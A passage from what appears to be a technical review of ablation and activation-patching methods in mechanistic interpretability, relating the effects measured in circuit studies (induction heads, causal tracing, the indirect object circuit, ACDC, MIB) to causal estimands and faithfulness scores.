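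Zero and mean ablation may agree because a component's mean activation is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two schemes on many grammatical tests, ablating the 1% of units that respond most to each test. The drops in performance under the two schemes had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Mean activations in these models were around 0.0001 or smaller, so both schemes inserted nearly the same value. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero.

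Much of the evidence on ablation comes from GPT-2, whose large gap between zero and mean ablation may not be typical of newer models, at least for units like these. But agreement between zero and mean ablation is weak evidence about paired patching, because both insert a constant, while paired patching inserts the unit's value from a different prompt.

### Zeroing the wrong thing

A programming error can change the result more than any choice of replacement. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer has 12 heads, and each head produces a vector of 64 numbers. The layer joins these into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads together. To zero a head, the programmer has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication.

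*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication. By then each number can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed part of every head's contribution and left the rest. On the copying task, where each prompt lists four words and repeats the first three, this version's scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

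Both versions insert zeros, so neither the choice of constant nor unfamiliar activations can explain a disagreement this large. The faulty code zeroes 64 coordinates of the layer's combined output, so its score has almost nothing to do with the head it is reported for. The fault is easy to miss because the scores look like ordinary ablation scores. The corrected code therefore includes an automatic test that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers before the projection and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged.

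## Which effect published circuit studies report

Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies published between 2020 and 2023 and found that no two used exactly the same method. The studies differed in which replacement values they used, whether they damaged a clean run or repaired a corrupted one, and whether they replaced the circuit or everything outside it. Few circuit studies name the exact quantity they estimate, but we can usually work it out from the two runs they compare.

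### Removing induction heads

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and the model later reads "Harry" again, the head attends to the word that followed it before and makes "Potter" more likely. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued that such heads produce much of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict a text better after reading more of it. They measured in-context learning as the gap between the model's average loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token and at the 500th. They zeroed heads in small models and recorded how much this gap shrank.

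At any single token, zeroing a head gives the component's total effect. But the gap is itself a comparison, in which a long context plays the part of the clean prompt and a short context plays the counterfactual. The ordinary gap is then the average total effect of having read more text, and the gap with the head at zero is a controlled direct effect. The difference between the two gaps is the portion eliminated. (This assumes that tokens at the two positions are equally hard to predict apart from the context.)

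As before, the portion eliminated can be large even if the head's output doesn't depend on the context. To measure only what the head passes on about the earlier text, a researcher could run the model on just the last 50 tokens and copy the head's output at the last token into the run with all 500. Olsson and colleagues claimed causal evidence only for small models. For larger models they relied on correlations, such as induction heads forming at the same point in training when in-context learning improves.

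### Recovering a fact from noise

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The method needs three runs:

- The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle".
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle".
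- The restored run keeps the noise but puts back the clean residual stream at one layer and one token.

The score is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored one. Because this is denoising, the score measures a pure indirect effect, with the noisy input as the counterfactual prompt. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

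The stream at that point carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so this result doesn't single out layer 15. Meng and colleagues therefore restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs over several neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

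Denoising makes the measured effect narrower than that conclusion because it leaves out interactions, so a component that helps only while other parts of the model still have the subject can score zero. The noise makes the effect broader because it destroys everything about the subject, including that it is a building with an English name. The recovered points cover all of this, whereas a matched prompt about the Eiffel Tower would have limited the effect to what differs between the two landmarks. Miller and colleagues add that noise can take the model far from its usual activations.

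### Searching with one effect and testing with another

The indirect object study measured three effects. Wang and colleagues found most of their circuit by path patching. They started from a clean run, replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the inputs of certain later heads. All other attention heads kept their clean outputs. The difference from the clean run is a path-specific effect, the part of the prompt's effect that passes through a specified path. When the receiver is the logits, this is also the head's direct effect, except that they let the MLPs respond to the change.

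"Interpretability in the Wild" tests the finished circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's mean over prompts from the same template. The 87% it reports is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. If the dataset contains both versions of each swapped-name pair, this ratio is the average controlled direct effect divided by the average total effect, as with zero ablation. It supports the claim that most of the model's preference for the right name remains when the other heads are held constant. It can't confirm the path-patching scores of individual heads, because it measures a different effect.

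Wang and colleagues included the Backup Name Movers in the circuit because of a third effect, the direct effect a head has after the regular Name Movers are knocked out. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recount that the study selected eight backup heads for which this effect exceeded a 2% threshold.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, ICLR 2025) has a similar split. Its components are sparse autoencoder features. It finds the important ones by estimating each feature's total indirect effect, which is how the metric on a clean prompt would change if the feature took its value from the matched prompt. It estimates these effects from gradients because patching thousands of features one by one would be slow.

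For the invented head from earlier sections, the metric on the clean prompt is 4 + m + m², with slope 1 + 2m. When the head moves from 3 to 1, the true effect is 10. Multiplying the slope at 3, which is 7, by the distance of 2 gives an estimate of 14. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients, a more accurate method that averages the slope at several points between the two values. Here the average slope is 5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 10.

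For data without matched prompts, they estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero, which is the feature's total effect. They then test the circuit by setting everything outside it to mean values. A feature can therefore enter the circuit because of a natural effect, while the circuit's reported score depends on those constants.

### Effects that depend on what is already missing

ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removes connections between components one at a time. Let D(S) be the average KL divergence between the full model's output and its output when the connections in the set S carry counterfactual values. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes a connection e if

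D(S with e added) − D(S) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Both terms come from runs on the clean prompt in which the connections removed so far already have counterfactual values. The difference is therefore the indirect effect through e in a partly ablated model, measured as a distance. A connection that helps the model and one that hinders it can receive the same score.

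ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests connections. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing the first one tested does not change the behaviour, so ACDC drops it. Removing the other would now destroy the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it, although the two were equally important in the intact model.

Adding up the accepted removals shows what the threshold guarantees:

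D(all removed connections) < τ × number of removed connections

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail. With a threshold of 0.01, the guarantee could allow a divergence as high as 320, which makes it useless. The evidence that an ACDC circuit reproduces the model's behaviour therefore comes from measuring the finished circuit's divergence from the full model. That measurement doesn't show how important each surviving connection is in the intact model.

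Vaidvanathan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditional effects vary. They patched each indirect object head in GPT-2 small with values from prompts with unrelated names, first alone and then together with other heads. The table gives the fall in the logit difference from patching each head, so a negative number means the model did better without that head's clean output.

| Head patched | Role | Effect in the intact model | Other heads already patched | Effect then |
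|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup Name Mover | 0.05 | Name Movers | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.36 | Name Movers | 0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover, writes the wrong name | −1.25 | L8H6, an S-Inhibition Head | −0.62 |

But for three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02 when the Name Movers were missing.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also claim that each direction of patching misranks certain heads. The four backups that resemble Name Movers rank 4th to 12th by denoising but 15th to 128th by noising. Heads that detect the repeated name rank high by noising but mostly fall outside the top 26 by denoising. These rankings are errors only if the 26 heads of the original circuit are the correct set. Wang and colleagues chose those heads using path-specific effects and group knockouts, so part of the disagreement arises because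 the methods estimate different effects.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Many circuit studies summarise their result in a normalised faithfulness score, the form that Marks and colleagues used:

Faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

A circuit's score is the metric on the clean prompt when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit, which for the empty circuit means replacing everything.

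Suppose the replacements come from the matched counterfactual prompt, and write R for everything outside the circuit. The circuit's score is then Y(x, R(x')). If every part of the model has its counterfactual value, the output is that of an ordinary counterfactual run, so the empty circuit's score is Y(x'). Substituting gives

Faithfulness = [Y(x, R(x')) − Y(x')] ÷ [Y(x) − Y(x')]

The numerator is the natural direct effect, where "direct" means bypassing R and so passing through the circuit. The denominator is the total effect. Since the total effect is the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect,

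1 − faithfulness = total indirect effect through R ÷ total effect

The result is exact under these conditions:

- When the circuit is empty, the replacements block every route by which the clean prompt could affect the output. Otherwise the empty circuit doesn't reproduce the counterfactual run.
- All the replacements for a prompt come from one ordinary run on its matched prompt.
- The metric is the same signed quantity in every run, for example the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A KL divergence from the full model doesn't qualify.
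- The researcher averages the scores over prompts before dividing.

If the researcher replaces connections instead of whole components, a head can send its recomputed output to one receiver and its counterfactual output to another. The formula still holds, with R as the set of replaced connections and the numerator as the effect along the circuit's connections.

We can calculate this score for the indirect object circuit from the figures that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. They left the MLPs unpatched, but both prompts of a pair end in the same word, and only attention heads can bring other information to that position. The final position therefore ends up exactly as in the counterfactual run, and 3.68 is the total effect. Patching the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so

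Faithfulness = 1 − 1.44 ÷ 3.68 = 61%

The original study obtained its 87% using template means and a circuit restricted to particular token positions, so the two percentages measure different things about the same heads.

Faithfulness scores for the parts of a model also don't have to add up to 100%. Patching the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, so the 118 other heads, treated as a circuit of their own, score 1 − 4.75 ÷ 3.68 = −29%. This score and the circuit's add up to 32% because each set of heads changes the effect of the other. A score of 100% doesn't mean that the rest of the model has no effect, since helpful and harmful effects outside the circuit can cancel.

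### Faithfulness under zero and mean ablation

With zeros or means, the empty circuit no longer reproduces the counterfactual run. If constants block every route from the prompt, the output is the same for every prompt. Call the metric in that case k, and let r be the constants outside the circuit. Then

1 − faithfulness = [Y(x) − Y(x, r)] ÷ [Y(x) − k]

The score divides the drop from replacing everything outside the circuit by the drop from replacing the whole model. Both drops are total effects of components, measured on a single prompt. The calculation uses no counterfactual prompt, so the score isn't generally a share of the prompt's effect.

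In the indirect object task, a balanced dataset cancels the empty model's fixed preference for "Mary" over "John", which raises the score when "Mary" is right and lowers it equally when "John" is right. So k averages zero over swapped-name pairs that receive the same constants, and the score is again the average controlled direct effect divided by the average total effect.

The invented metric Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m² shows the difference on a single pair. Suppose x is the circuit's state and the head is the only part outside the circuit. The state is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt or under zero ablation, and its mean is ½.

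| Replacement | Circuit's score | Empty circuit's score | Faithfulness | Direct effect ÷ total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value | 6 | 1 | 33% | 33% (natural) |
| Zero | 4 | 0 | 25% | 27% (controlled) |
| Mean | 10 | 6 | 40% | 53% (controlled) |

Only the counterfactual value makes the last two columns equal. Under mean ablation they differ by 13 percentage points even in this small example.

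### A benchmark built on counterfactual values

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. It covers the indirect object task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It uses the normalised score and always tests circuits with counterfactual values, so its scores are natural direct effects divided by total effects if the conditions above hold. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, because the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

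The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One summary score is the area under the resulting curve. Another is the circuit-model distance, for which lower is better. It is the area between the curve and 1, which equals the average size of the total indirect effect through the excluded connections as a share of the total effect.

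Half of the weight in this distance falls on circuits that contain more than half of the model, which are much larger than those researchers usually try to explain. The two largest circuit sizes are half of the connections and all of them, and the benchmark draws a straight line between them. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model therefore scores 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

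The table compares circuits found by edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, using three kinds of replacement. The last column gives the chance that the method ranks a true connection above a false one in a model trained to contain a known circuit, so higher is better.

| Replacement used in the search | Distance, indirect object task, GPT-2 small | Distance, same task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
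|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Mueller and colleagues had expected counterfactual values to do best because the test also uses them. The last column supports this explanation, since the advantage disappears when methods are scored against a known circuit. A good score on the benchmark is evidence that a method finds the connections that carry the chosen contrast, but weaker evidence that it would do well with other replacement values.

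Measuring every connection's indirect effect exactly, instead of estimating it from gradients, gave the best distance in GPT-2 small (0.02) but a poor one in Qwen-2.5 (0.49). The exact method ranked connections in the known circuit worse than chance, at 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many connections together.

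### Restoring the circuit or removing the rest

Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a circuit by patching. Each estimates a different effect.

| Run | What the researcher patches | Result expected of a good circuit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | the circuit, to counterfactual values | the behaviour disappears | total indirect effect through the circuit |
| Counterfactual | the circuit, to clean values | the behaviour returns | pure indirect effect through the circuit |
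| Clean | everything else, to counterfactual values | the behaviour remains | natural direct effect around everything else |
| Counterfactual | everything else, to clean values | the behaviour stays absent | pure indirect effect through everything else |

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a small model completes Python documentation, and restored the circuit in a counterfactual run. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, removed everything outside the circuit from a clean run. Both tests are meant to show that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the first is much easier to pass.

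The two tests can disagree about the same circuit. Suppose head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, head B copies A, and the metric is B's output. The proposed circuit is B alone. Restoring B's clean output in a counterfactual run raises the metric from 0 to 1, so the circuit passes this test, but only because B's stored output was computed from A's clean output. If the researcher instead runs the clean prompt with A set to its counterfactual value, B copies the 0 and the metric is 0.

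### The studies side by side

| Study | Replacement value | Runs compared | Effect | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues (2020) | value from the matched prompt | original prompt, with and without the patch | pure indirect effect | a few heads and neurons carry much of the gender bias |
| Olsson and colleagues (2022) | zero | ordinary and ablated, early and late in a text | portion eliminated | induction heads produce much of in-context learning |
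| Meng and colleagues (2022) | clean value | noisy input, with and without the restored value | pure indirect effect relative to noise | middle MLPs recall facts |
| Wang and colleagues (2022), search | value from a prompt with unrelated names | clean prompt, with and without a patch along one path | path-specific effect | which heads do the task and how they connect |
| Wang and colleagues, test | template mean | clean prompt, with and without ablating other heads | controlled direct effect ÷ total effect | the circuit explains most of the behaviour |
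| Conmy and colleagues (2023) | counterfactual value | clean prompt, before and after removing one more connection | indirect effect in a partly ablated model | the remaining connections implement the behaviour |
| Hanna and colleagues (2023) | counterfactual value | clean prompt, with and without the other paths | natural direct effect along the circuit | the circuit computes "greater than" |
| Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) | clean value | counterfactual prompt, with and without the restored circuit | pure indirect effect | the circuit completes documentation |
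| McGrath and colleagues (2023) | a layer's output on other prompts | same prompt, ordinary and ablated | component's direct and total effects | later layers compensate for ablation |
| Gould and colleagues (2023) | mean or random value | same prompt, ordinary and ablated | component's direct, indirect and total effects | some heads increment sequences |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues (2024) | mean | full model and pruned model | total effect of the removed components | the pruned model can still do the task |
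| Marks and colleagues (2025), search | value from the matched prompt | clean prompt, with and without the patch, estimated from gradients | total indirect effect | which features matter |
| Marks and colleagues, test | mean | circuit, full model and empty circuit | ratio of ablation drops, or controlled direct effect ÷ total effect if balanced | the features explain the behaviour |
| Mueller and colleagues, *MIB* | counterfactual value | circuit, full model and empty circuit | natural direct effect ÷ total effect | which methods find the best circuits |
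| Li and Subramani (2026) | zero or mean | same prompt, ordinary and ablated | total effect of a whole circuit | circuits of heads and MLPs are not specific to their tasks |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | value from the matched prompt | both prompts, each with and without the patch | total and pure indirect effects, and their interaction | noising and denoising miss different heads |

The effect matches the claim most closely in the pruning study, because García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted to build the ablated model itself. The match is loosest where a paper uses an effect to support a claim about what the model stores or how it works, as with causal tracing.

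### Naming the estimand

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to state the estimand, the class of interventions needed to measure it, and the equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that the experiment can't tell apart. They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Ablations also leave some explanations indistinguishable. For example, paired patching can't distinguish a useless head from one that outputs 3 on every prompt and that later layers rely on, but zero ablation can.

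They also ran a pilot study of the language in 50 interpretability papers. They placed 186 claims, and the method behind each, on Pearl's three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded so that they could be read as being on a higher rung than their method. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. An AI model made the initial classifications, and agreement among the seven models that classified the claims was only moderate (0.56 for the size of the gap between claim and method, where 1 is perfect agreement). The overall rate falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. The study measures how the wording could be read and doesn't test whether the findings are true.

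Joshi and colleagues put activation patching on the intervention rung and regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output on that run if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that to answer it, a researcher must infer the hidden factors behind that particular run, change the activation, and then predict the output with those factors held fixed. In their view, patching performs only the second step.

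The objection holds for a patient, whose hidden factors are unknown, but there is nothing left to infer for a network. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network has no internal randomness once the input and the intervention are fixed. The only outside factor is the prompt, which the researcher has, so running the Eiffel Tower prompt with layer 5 overwritten answers the counterfactual question exactly. If the model samples its words at random, the researcher can compare logits or reuse the random seed. The codebook for the pilot study lists patching on one particular prompt as a counterfactual method, which fits this view better than it fits the paper's main argument.

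The three steps become hard to carry out when the question is about a concept instead of an activation. The Colosseum activations differ from the Eiffel Tower ones in many ways besides the city, so we can't learn from the patched run what the model would have said if it had only taken the tower to be in Rome. Counterfactual runs on one circuit, however many, also can't prove that no other circuit would do as well. Many of the gaps in the pilot study involve words like "encodes", which makes a claim about meaning, or "the circuit", which implies that there is only one. The concern about wording is justified, but these claims lack evidence about meaning and uniqueness, not counterfactual outputs, which are easy to get.

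Asiaee proposes a form for the estimand. The researcher states a distribution of prompts and a distribution of interventions, and the reported score is the average over both:

Estimand = average of score(prompt, intervention)

This covers all the replacement schemes, since each amounts to a different distribution of interventions. The definition of the score must still specify which runs to compare, because the same replacement can give a direct or an indirect effect.

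Asiaee applies this to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, restoring sets of heads to their clean values in a corrupted run. The score for each prompt pair is the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that is recovered, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Without clipping, the score would be the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect.

The other half of the proposal is a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results before deciding to stop. In one version, a hypothetical gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. If the bets against a value multiply the gambler's money by 20, the method rules that value out at 95% confidence. After 2,000 tests, this method gave a margin of about ±0.005, while a simpler one that ignores how much the scores vary gave ±0.070. The table shows how many tests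 the betting method needed to establish that the average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests needed for 0.90 | Tests needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The estimates are precise, but they don't show that three heads perform 96% of the computation, because the three are Name Movers, whose clean outputs already contain what earlier heads computed, as with head B above. The same is true in the figures from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, where the Name Mover L9H9 has a denoising effect of 2.575, or 70% of the total effect of 3.68, but a noising effect of only 0.294, or 8%. Clipping also hides some of the variation, since recoveries of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1 without clipping and 0.75 when 1.5 is clipped to 1.

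Asiaee acknowledges that a confidence sequence can't establish whether the metric captures the mechanism of interest. The paper's sensitivity tests vary the strength of the intervention and the measure of disagreement in a small image classifier. They don't compare replacement schemes in GPT-2.

A usable statement of the estimand can fit in a sentence or two, which should give the prompts and the rule for making each counterfactual, the parts and token positions replaced, the source of the new values, the runs compared, and the metric, including whether averaging comes before any division. For the 2026 study of the indirect object circuit, it could read: "Over 1,000 prompt pairs, in which the counterfactual prompt has three unrelated names, we gave the 118 heads outside the circuit their counterfactual outputs at every token position. This lowered the logit difference on the clean prompt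 by 1.44 on average, out of an average total effect of 3.68." A reader can identify this as a total indirect effect and calculate the faithfulness of 61% without knowing the paper's term for it.
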